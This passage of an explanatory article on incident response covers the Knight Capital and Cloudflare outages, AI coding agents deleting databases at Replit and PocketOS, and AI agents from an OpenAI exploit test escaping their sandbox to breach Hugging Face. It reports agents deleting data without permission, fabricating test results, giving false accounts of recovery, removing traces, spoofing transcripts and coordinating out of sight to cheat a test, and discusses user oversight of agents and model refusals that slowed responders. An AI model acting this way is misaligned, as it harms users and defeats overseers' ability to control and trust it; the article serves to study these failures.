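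Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday morning. In response, the firm restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. After the 2012 loss, investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for most of the company. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the 2010 rule.

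## Cloudflare, November 2025: a fault mistaken for an attack

Knight's staff looked for the cause in their own latest change and made the loss worse by undoing it. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an outside attack, but the cause was a change the company had made 23 minutes before the first errors. Cloudflare's network sits between roughly a fifth of all websites and their visitors. It keeps copies of pages close to visitors and filters out hostile traffic, including distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which come from many machines at once. When the network failed, X, OpenAI and many other services failed with it. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed postmortem the same day.

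### How a permissions change took websites offline

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Its model uses about 60 traits of a request, called features, which Cloudflare lists in a "feature file". Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every server on its network.

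To build the file, a program queried a database for the columns of a table without specifying which part of the database to search. This hadn't mattered before, because only one part was visible to the program's account. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving accounts explicit access to a second part, which held the underlying data for the same tables. The query then returned a list with repeated columns, and the program put all of them in the file.

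The software that read the file on each server had room for 200 features and normally needed 60. The new file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling would have given only 120 features, so the number must have more than tripled. The software couldn't handle the excess, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots based on this score also blocked people.

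### What responders saw, by the clock

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers start changing the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, and open an incident call three minutes later |
| 11:48 | Cloudflare posts its first public notice |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software, and errors ease |
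| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is on every server, and most traffic flows normally |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

In the time budget, noticing took 3 minutes, explaining took 126, and deciding and acting took 53. The search for an explanation took up more than two-thirds of the main outage, which lasted about three hours. Full recovery came 5 hours and 38 minutes after the first errors, because engineers still had to restart other services and a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard.

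The most misleading evidence was that the service kept recovering. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the file was bad only if the program queried a part they had already updated, so every five minutes the network could receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Cloudflare says this is very unusual for an internal error and led the team to suspect an attack.

A simple model shows when this pattern would be strongest. Suppose that engineers have updated a share $f$ of the database and that each query lands on a random part of it. A file is then bad with probability $f$, and the chance that it differs from the previous one is

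$$2f(1-f).$$

The chance that the network switches between working and failing from one configuration file to the next is highest, at one half, when the update is half done. It falls to zero when the update is complete, and the network then stays down. Engineers introduce changes gradually to limit the damage from a mistake, but here the gradual update made the fault seem to come and go.

Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, where it tells customers about problems, also went down. Another company hosted the page, which didn't depend on Cloudflare's network, so an attacker targeting Cloudflare could explain both failures but a fault inside Cloudflare could not.

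In their internal chat, engineers also worried that the outage was caused by another of the large DDoS attacks that had recently come from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. According to SC Media, Cloudflare's success in blocking record attacks gave the attackers a motive for revenge, which made a reprisal "a logical immediate conclusion".

The first symptom also suggested an attack. Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare products rely on, was returning errors, and the team investigated "elevated traffic levels" there. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which are sensible responses to an overload whether or not an attacker caused it.

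But not everyone had concluded that it was an attack. Cloudflare attributes the suspicion about the status page to "some of the team". TidBITS's *Cloudflare Outage Takes Down Large Swaths of the Internet* (2025) reproduces the 11:48 notice, which described an "internal service degradation".

### What changed their minds?

By 13:37 the team blamed a bad file of Cloudflare's own rather than an attack. Cloudflare doesn't say which evidence convinced them, or when the last person stopped suspecting an attack. Two earlier developments probably helped. The 13:05 workaround moved Workers KV and a login service onto an older version of the failing software, and their errors fell. Changing the version of one program should not have helped much if a flood of traffic had been overwhelming the network. The service's temporary recoveries, the strangest feature of the incident, also stopped once every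 part of the database was producing bad files, although a sustained attack could also have caused constant failure.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the diagnosis as unusually slow for Cloudflare and attributes the delay to the status page's coincidental outage. That is plausible, but nobody can say how many of the 126 minutes responders lost by suspecting an attack. The intermittent fault would have been confusing even without that suspicion.

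Other evidence pointed to a fault all along. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) used ThousandEyes' own monitoring to show that network paths to Cloudflare were clear, without the delays or lost data that a huge flood of traffic would often cause. Requests were reaching the servers, which were failing to process them. A test of the same website could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45, a regular interval that suggests a scheduled job. But neither clue was conclusive, because some attacks exhaust servers without filling the network, and attackers can send traffic in bursts. The five-minute interval is also much easier to spot for someone who already knows how often Cloudflare made the file.

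Freezing all automatic updates during a recovery might have ended the outage without a diagnosis, because the servers would have kept the good file. But the feature file helped Cloudflare keep up with hostile bots, so engineers who thought they were under attack had a reason to keep updating it. Afterwards, Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network.

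### How engineers form and drop explanations

Postmortems usually leave out most of the explanations that responders considered and rejected. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) tried to recover them for one outage at Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked. Eight engineers responded to the outage. Allspaw used process tracing, which reconstructs what people knew and thought at each point. He combined chat transcripts, alerts, code changes and records of which graphs people had opened, then used these records to prompt participants' memories in interviews.

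On 4 December 2014, during the Christmas shopping season, Etsy's personalised homepage stopped loading properly. A detailed blog summary of the thesis, also called *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the times. Reports began at 1:06 pm. By 1:19 the engineers were discussing whether to turn off the page's sidebar, which they could do without knowing what was wrong. At 1:24 they suspected a shop featured on the page. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop, and at 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to it. The sidebar showed that post, and the system didn't store the resulting error message, so every visit to the homepage triggered a new request for the closed shop.

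The summary gives the number of hypotheses as five, but a map from the thesis, reproduced in *Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018), has about a dozen, some of them narrower versions of others. They include network changes, a database change and several problems with stored copies of pages. Engineers posted their ideas in the chat, and each idea led to a search for evidence to confirm or refute it. For example, one engineer's report that the featured shop was loading normally counted against the featured-shop explanation.

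Allspaw found that the engineers used three rules of thumb for diagnosis. They first looked for a recent change to the software. If none fitted, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They started with the possibility that came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or an old one that had been painful to diagnose.

The third rule fits Cloudflare's suspicion of Aisuru well. The first rule would have favoured the 11:05 permissions change, but that was in a database with no obvious connection to the failing websites. Cloudflare doesn't say when anyone first considered the change.

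The fourth rule, for repairs, was to rely on colleagues to check a change. Etsy's engineers did this, and twice went ahead before the automated tests had finished. Allspaw's survey of 32 engineers suggested that this was common. One engineer was more willing to skip the tests when restoring old code, because it had already run on the live site. The same reasoning would have supported Knight's repair.

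One outage can't establish how engineers behave in general, but other cases show a similar pattern. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* came out of a March 2017 workshop where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University discussed three incidents in detail. The researchers included David Woods, who studied automation surprise in pilots. The researchers found that responders began by looking broadly around the system for ideas, before they had a specific hypothesis to test. Responders then quickly formed, tested and abandoned several explanations, and treated each repair partly as an experiment.

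In one of the three incidents, a system for building and testing software had stalled. The engineers suspected a message service that an outside supplier ran. Its console showed that it was healthy, and the supplier assured them that it wasn't the problem. They moved to a new copy of the service anyway, and this fixed the fault. If they had been wrong, their persistence would have looked like fixation, although they had reason to doubt the supplier, which had recently had trouble in the same data centre.

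In another incident, even simple commands took minutes to run. A program recorded every command for auditors, but the logging system it wrote to was blocked, so the commands engineers typed to investigate the problem got stuck too. The engineers didn't suspect the logging system until late. SNAFUcatchers call this kind of circular dependence a "strange loop". Cloudflare had two strange loops during its outage. Its debugging tools used so much processing power on the errors that they slowed the network, and most customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down.

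The workshop's participants chose incidents that they had handled successfully, so these cases can't show how often teams get stuck on a wrong explanation.

### The cost of more responders

Teams bring in more people to get a fresh view and because nobody understands the whole of a large system. But somebody has to brief each newcomer, give them a task and keep track of the results. SNAFUcatchers point out that the people best able to do this are usually the ones trying to solve the problem. Responders often call experts only after the obvious repairs have failed, so the experts also have to learn what everyone has tried and how that has changed the system.

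Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, studied these costs across 62 incident responses at four organisations over three years. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep online services running.) In one outage she has written about, responders proposed eight hypotheses in under seven minutes and discarded five after investigating them. Within ten minutes, there were ten responders, and they had contacted three other support teams and thousands of users.

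Sharing hypotheses in an open chat lets other experts see when they might be needed, but it also attracts spectators. An earlier abstract from the same project, *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* (2019), describes channels that several hundred people were watching. The spectators' interruptions could drive the core team into private channels, where it could think, but then everyone else lost track of which explanations the team was still considering.

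Many companies put one person, an incident commander, in charge of coordination. Maguire found that this can slow the response when events speed up, because the commander has to follow the technical work closely enough to direct it while also managing a growing number of people. This is a good reason to let experienced engineers coordinate directly, but weaker evidence for abolishing the role. Maguire did not assign commanders at random, and companies probably appoint them more readily in incidents that are already going badly.

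Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that AI responders will need to put the same effort into coordination. Any single AI agent will fixate in some incidents, it argues, so companies will need teams of agents, people or both, who must keep one another informed. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but a test of one agent working alone would miss the effort that coordination takes.

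### Two opposite mistakes

Treating a fault as an attack mainly wastes time. People look for an intruder, restrict legitimate traffic and pay less attention to their own recent changes. Treating an attack as a fault gives the attacker more time, and ordinary repairs can make matters worse. Restarting a machine may erase evidence from its memory, and restoring a service may let the intruder back in. In 2026, OpenAI mistook an intrusion for a service problem.

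Let $p$ be the chance of an attack, $F$ the extra cost of treating a fault as an attack, and $A$ the extra cost of treating an attack as a fault. If a team can pursue only one explanation at first, assuming an attack is cheaper on average when

$$pA > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+A}.$$

If an intruder could do nine times as much harm as the delay, a 10% chance of an attack is enough to justify assuming one. But Cloudflare's engineers feared a flood of traffic, which does most of its harm while it lasts. For a flood, both mistakes mainly prolong the outage, so $A$ is closer to $F$ and the threshold is closer to 50%. The argument for assuming an attack is therefore much stronger for a suspected intrusion than for Cloudflare's case. A team with enough people can investigate both possibilities at once, though it then has to spend effort on coordination.

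Cloudflare's customers had to make a similar decision, whether to wait or to change their internet addresses so that visitors reached their servers without going through Cloudflare. ThousandEyes saw the first customers switch at about 11:48, around the time of Cloudflare's public notice, and inferred that they had been waiting for confirmation. They may also have needed those 20 minutes to notice the problem and prepare the change. X switched at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but data took 112 milliseconds to travel between Tokyo and its servers, compared with 1.2 milliseconds through Cloudflare.

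Bypassing Cloudflare was a good remedy for the fault, but in a real attack it would have exposed customers' own servers to the hostile traffic that Cloudflare normally filters out. Some customers stayed exposed for a day or more after the repair. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

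## Replit and PocketOS: AI agents that deleted databases before anyone could react

Cloudflare's engineers spent two hours looking for the change that had broken their network. In the Replit and PocketOS accidents, by contrast, users could ask the AI coding agents what they had done. The agents answered quickly and in detail, but some of the Replit agent's answers were false.

### Replit: a deletion that could be undone

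In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an app on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code based on the user's description of the app. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. By 13 July he was complaining that the agent had added invented people to his database and overwritten it without asking. Three days later the agent admitted making up test results.

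Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it.

On 18 July Lemkin found the app's live database empty. It had held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent first told him that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Later it said it had seen an empty database, "panicked", and run a database command without permission. It added that Lemkin had told it to stop, but by then it was too late.

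These statements are hard to reconcile. If the database was already empty when the agent ran the command, that command didn't empty it. And if Lemkin was there to say "stop", the data didn't vanish while he was logged out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. A timestamped log of database commands would have shown which command deleted it and when.

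The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. It said that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, didn't cover databases and that every version of his was gone. The next day Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack noted that, according to Replit's own quick-start guide, a rollback included database changes.

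Lemkin called the agent's false statements lies. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, which could explain why it guessed wrong about the rollback. This is a weaker explanation for its claim that versions had been destroyed, because it was describing an event that never happened. Lemkin spent part of the incident believing that recoverable data was lost.

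### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what followed.

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with a login credential. It looked for another and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed almost any other action at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its backups, and Crane says the deletion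 took nine seconds.

Crane doesn't say how he found out, but within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive. The deletion had already finished by then, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

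Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later restored the database. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane had therefore been wrong about the damage too, although the agent hadn't misled him. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and its staff didn't correct this for more than a day.

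Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both agree that the agent had far more power than the job required.

### When the agent is the main witness

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. An agent asked to explain a disaster may therefore produce a plausible apology whatever the actual cause.

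The way people ask makes this worse. At Replit, Lemkin's question already contained most of the answer. He asked the agent to confirm that it had ignored the freeze and wiped the whole database without his permission. The agent said yes and listed its offences, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

In May 2026, an agent reported a deletion that hadn't happened. A Railway customer had asked the company's own agent why a database had crashed. By the customer's account, the agent said it had erased the storage volume and made a new one, and advised restoring from a backup, which the customer didn't have. The customer posted screenshots under the title *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026). Railway's support bot replied that both changes were marked "Discarded" in the screenshots, so Railway had never applied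 them.

Other agents report their mistakes accurately. In July 2026, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, destroyed it and reported what it had done. Backups saved only part of the data. An accurate report reads much like a false one, so the overseer has to check it against other evidence.

| What the agent said | What was true | What could have corrected it |
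|---|---|---|
| Replit: something had cleared the data | The agent had deleted it | A log of database commands |
| Replit: a rollback was impossible | It worked | The user guide, or trying it |
| Railway, May 2026: the volume was gone | The deletion never took effect | The status of the change |
| PocketOS: it had guessed that only staging would be affected | Plausible, but unproven | Notes and commands from before the deletion |

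These records help only if the agent can't alter them, and agents falsified records in the 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI. Records can also be wrong without tampering, as with Railway's missing backups. The most important question in the first hour is whether the data still exists, and trying to restore a copy is often the best way to find out.

### How closely do people supervise agents?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction to the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about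 45 seconds, while one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls users' inattention to what they approve "approval fatigue".

The 97% approval rate doesn't establish fatigue by itself. If 3% of the agent's commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would someone who refused 3% at random. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when they can judge a whole piece of work. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% figure is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous command.

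Anthropic tested how carefully people review permission requests by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which Anthropic now uses by default in place of most requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

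Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own data at risk. People guarding their own company's database may well do better, but the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that many of them would tire too.

The interruption figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic takes the higher rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. But these users may also interrupt more because those who approve everything in advance have no other way to object, or because they take on harder tasks. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

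These figures don't measure what users believed the agent was doing. Researchers sometimes freeze a flight simulator, hide the displays, and ask the pilot what is happening and what will happen next. A similar test for users of coding agents would measure their understanding much more directly than counting clicks.

### Approve, interrupt or undo?

Crane mentions no request for his approval before the deletion. If there had been one, the agent would have waited for an answer, and the nine seconds would not have mattered. But the user would still have had to understand the command, which contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification code for the volume, but nothing to show that the volume held live data. A careful reader could have refused anyway, since the task didn't call for deleting anything. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, between one user in twenty and one in six would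 have refused.

Once the agent had sent the request, watching and interrupting would have been nearly useless. Even someone watching the screen would have needed twelve seconds to respond, assuming three seconds each to notice the problem, explain it, decide what to do and act. Stopping the agent also would not have cancelled the request already sent to Railway. An attentive user would have had a better chance earlier, when the agent began searching unrelated files for a credential, and could have stopped it then without foreseeing the deletion.

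Slower accidents leave more time to intervene. In September 2026, a coding agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. At a steady pace, that is about 466 files a second, so someone who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would have saved four-fifths of them. A rule that paused the agent after, for example, 100 deletions would have saved nearly all of them, but it would not have stopped the single request in the PocketOS incident.

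Extra time helps little if the user sees no sign of trouble. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that its deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a user who asked OpenAI's Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project. The user realised that Codex was deleting files across the whole drive only when error messages appeared about files it had no permission to delete. The user lost 700 gigabytes of data.

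Making deletions reversible would have worked best at PocketOS. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when customers made them through its website, but it carried out requests from programs immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway extended the delay to those requests after the accident. The deletion took nine seconds, but Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have let him restore the volume without knowing why the agent had deleted it or which token it had used.

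An undo function depends on someone noticing the loss in time and knowing that the function exists. Replit had one that Lemkin could use, but the agent's false statement nearly kept him from using it. Replit now keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. Restoring an old version can also discard good work done since then.

Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, but Claude judged each action separately, with limited knowledge of the systems affected. For example, before Railway changed its rules, a volume deletion could be reversed if made on the website but took effect immediately if made by a program, and this difference was not visible in the command.

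## Hugging Face, July 2026: alerts that paged no one

The agents at Replit and PocketOS damaged the systems of people who had chosen to use them. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. Its security software detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody on call was paged, and the agents operated undisturbed for most of a weekend.

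OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse such work. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and took over a computer elsewhere on the internet to use as a base. From there they entered Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face later concluded that the agents were after the test's solutions.

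### From a foothold to broad control

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to its own summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
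|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test and setting up a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and taking over servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and removing traces |

On Saturday, the agents acted once every 11 seconds on average. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from first foothold to full control of individual servers at 4 hours and 53 minutes. According to noze, they had that control at 19:53, which would put the foothold at about 15:00. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential to become administrators of several internal clusters, or groups of servers. The credential belonged to a shared service that had far more power than it needed because it was set up wrongly.

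The agents were not especially fast. They took about ten times as long to control a server as CrowdStrike's average breakout time for 2025, which was 29 minutes. The two measures aren't identical, and the agents may have gained lesser privileges earlier. But a responder paged on Saturday afternoon would have had hours to act before the agents controlled whole clusters.

### Why nobody got a page

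Early in the intrusion, each probe by an agent looked much like normal work, because Hugging Face's own programs constantly read datasets, start jobs and use credentials. Rob T. Lee, formerly of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. Writing for SANS, he explains that no single probe reached the thresholds for escalation.

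Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one weekend in a thousand brings an intrusion, and that each of five kinds of alert is three times as likely in such a weekend as in a normal one. A single alert raises the chance of an intrusion to about 0.3%, and nobody should wake up for that. If all five appear, and they are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 3^5 \approx 0.24,$$

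or about one chance in five. Real alerts are rarely independent, because one harmless job can set off several, so the true gain is smaller. Even so, a combination can deserve a page when none of its parts does.

Hugging Face had a system for finding such combinations. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model triaged the company's security alerts and that correlating them exposed the intrusion. It also says the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". It doesn't explain what happened to the alerts over the weekend.

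SANS reports that Hugging Face explained in a debrief to security leaders that the alerts arrived at the wrong severity over a weekend, and that no one on call was ever paged. The SANS page is less exact than Hugging Face's timeline. It gives about 20,000 commands and puts the foothold on the fourth day, while the timeline puts it on the third. It also matches each failure to courses that SANS sells. But the timeline supports the central point. According to noze's summary of it, several security tools produced signals, but the severity did not rise as it should have.

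Accounts differ on where the process broke. According to noze, nobody assembled the signals into a single picture during the attack, which would mean Hugging Face needed better correlation. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the AI system correlated the signals but did not escalate the alert to the on-call team. If so, the software had already done the difficult part, and the problem was a rule about severity.

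Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so staff probably first understood it on Monday, the day they cut the agents off. The agents' last recorded action came 39 and a half hours after they became administrators of the clusters. Nearly all of that time counts as $t_{\text{notice}}$ in the time budget. A page on Saturday night could have stopped the agents before they explored the source code on Sunday or copied data out on Monday.

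The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group that published the post-mortem, advises companies to correlate activity across systems instead of triaging single alerts. SANS recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program would use, and reports that Hugging Face's team agreed it should have had some. SANS expects an agent issuing thousands of commands to touch a decoy within the first hour. Nobody has tested that on this attack, and a decoy alert would also have achieved nothing if it had paged no one. But decoys cause so few false alarms that a team can safely let their alerts wake people.

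### Containment before a full explanation

Once Hugging Face's staff were working on the intrusion, they cut off the agents' access, closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, and revoked the stolen credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and rebuilt about a third of the company's systems from clean copies.

Lee says the rebuild was so extensive because the agents had left pieces of benchmark code around the network, and responders couldn't distinguish these from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's continuing access. Working out which pieces were harmless would have taken time, and one mistake could have left the intruder inside. Rebuilding was expensive, but it removed both the benchmark code and any rootkits without responders having to tell them apart.

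The same approach works for credentials, because a team that replaces all of them doesn't need to know which ones an intruder took. At Hugging Face, a first automated search of the records found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had split up, compressed and scrambled their messages. Replacing only the secrets found in that search would have left the other three-quarters in use.

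### The models that refused

While stopping the intrusion, responders also retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside computer the agents used as a base. They then had more than 17,000 recorded events to explain, and much of the text was scrambled.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models through commercial services. The models needed to read the attacker's commands and malicious code, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained them. Hugging Face wrote that the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It didn't name the models on 16 July, but noze and Tech Trenches used the later timeline to identify them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

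The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without a provider's filter. Using the model, the team reproduced the agents' scrambling method, decoded most of the messages, listed the exposed credentials and put the events in order. Running it in-house also kept the attack records, and the passwords in them, inside the company.

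A safety filter that let through anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would also let attackers through. Hugging Face did not conclude that commercial models should have no filters, and the case doesn't establish that. Tech Trenches describes programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give approved security teams access to models that refuse less. Companies have to apply for this access, so it makes sense to do so before an intrusion.

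Fortune (2026) counts the incident among the first few documented attacks of this kind, so few response plans would have allowed for a refusal. A refusal during an attack delays the response, although Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include an estimate of the delay.

### How far can the reconstruction be trusted?

Hugging Face wrote that AI let it do "in hours what would usually take days". This is the company's own estimate, and no second team did the same work by hand for comparison. In its disclosure, the company also didn't say how many of the model's conclusions people checked.

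Some conclusions are easier to trust because they can be checked. Decoding a message with the wrong key produces gibberish, and the agents' messages carried checksums, short codes that show whether any of the text has changed. Hugging Face also compared the agents' logs with its own platform's records. If a log lists a command and the platform recorded its effect at the same time, the command almost certainly ran.

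The difficult cases are those where the two records disagree. The agents removed some of their traces on Monday, so an action that appears only in their logs may have happened and left no other record, or may never have happened. Lee writes that the evidence was full of the agents' monologues and that the agents had unintentionally fabricated some of it. Agents also spoofed 7% of the OpenAI transcripts that outside investigators examined, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These transcripts were not Hugging Face's logs, but the same group of agents produced both.

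In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that its analysis had separated real effects from "decoy activity". The word "decoy" implies an intent to mislead investigators, a natural assumption about an attacker. Lee's account suggests that at least some of the confusing material was left over from a benchmark. The responders had to discard it either way, but whether it was meant to mislead them matters to anyone trying to infer what the intruder wanted.

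Hugging Face's most reassuring findings came from ordinary checks. It compared its published software with known fingerprints and found no changes, and records of network traffic showed no bulk copying from an internal database. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into these results. The agents had permission to change source code, so they may have been able to alter the software even though no altered version shipped. Data could still have left even though staff found no bulk copying in the records they reviewed.

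The figure of 17,600 is similarly limited because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered from incomplete logs. The real total could be considerably higher.

GLM-5.2 is another source of uncertainty. SANS reports that the team had not yet checked the model for hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to overlook certain kinds of code, though there is no sign that it had any. Comparing the summary with platform records would have caught an invented event more easily than an omitted one, because nobody looks for an event that the summary leaves out.

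### What the first account got right

Hugging Face published its first account three days after it cut the agents off, and five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The main points held up. AI agents had run the whole attack, they had come in through dataset processing, and they had not tampered with public models. Hugging Face even suspected that the attacker had built on a tool for security research, which is close to what a test of hacking ability is. Later evidence changed or added a good deal:

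| Question | First disclosure, 16 July | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the attacker? | An agent system using an unknown model | OpenAI's models, mainly one for internal research |
| How many agents were there? | No number, only a "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes | About 700 |
| How long did it last? | "Over a weekend" | About four and a half days, with two and a half inside Hugging Face |
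| What did they reach? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Also five customer datasets, an internal database and some source code |
| What did they want? | Not stated | To cheat on a test |

OpenAI identified the models in its technical report on the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company had missed its own warning signs for weeks. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only on 20 July.

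The number of agents comes from an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number on the board at about 1,200, of whom 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had written of "the agent", even in its detailed timeline of 27 July. A victim could easily make this mistake, because hundreds of agents that share a base and a set of stolen credentials look much like one very active intruder.

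Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the test's solutions, but according to noze, the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Both are forms of cheating. The five customer datasets fit either motive, since Hugging Face could say only that their names and files suggested a link to such tests.

The duration may change again. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face's user accounts and systems since 13 May. This doesn't contradict the two and a half days, which count only the time the agents were inside. If the report is right, Hugging Face had two months, instead of two days, to notice the agents' activity.

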